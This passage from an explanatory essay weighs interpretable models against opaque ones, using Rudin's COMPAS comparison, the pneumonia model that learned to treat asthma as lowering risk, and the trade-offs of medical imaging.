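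Rudin also disputed that simpler models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to assess whether defendants will reoffend. A few rules based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. A defendant can read these rules and notice if the court has miscounted their offences.

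Readable models also make some shortcuts easier to find. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, because hospitals gave asthma patients more intensive care. Doctors could see this rule and remove it before it led anyone to send those patients home. A neural network trained on the same data could have learned the same pattern without making it visible.

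The usual reply is that readable models work best for tables of meaningful quantities, such as income and age. For a chest X-ray, a list of pixel weights would be no easier to understand than a network's activations. Using a readable model can also lead to more deaths if it is less accurate. If it misses 6% of cancers and an opaque model misses 4%, it misses 20 more in every 1,000 patients with cancer. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective.

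The analogy with drugs shows that careful testing can justify using a system nobody can fully explain, but it is only partly convincing, since a classifier can pass a test at one hospital by using a shortcut that fails at the next. Rudin's argument is much stronger for a credit score based on a few dozen known quantities, and a lender that prefers an opaque model should at least measure how much accuracy it gains. For images, engineers can compromise by having a network predict named findings, such as cloudy lungs, and combining them in a short formula. A doctor can check the formula and compare each finding with the X-ray, but it is still just as hard to tell why the network reported a finding.
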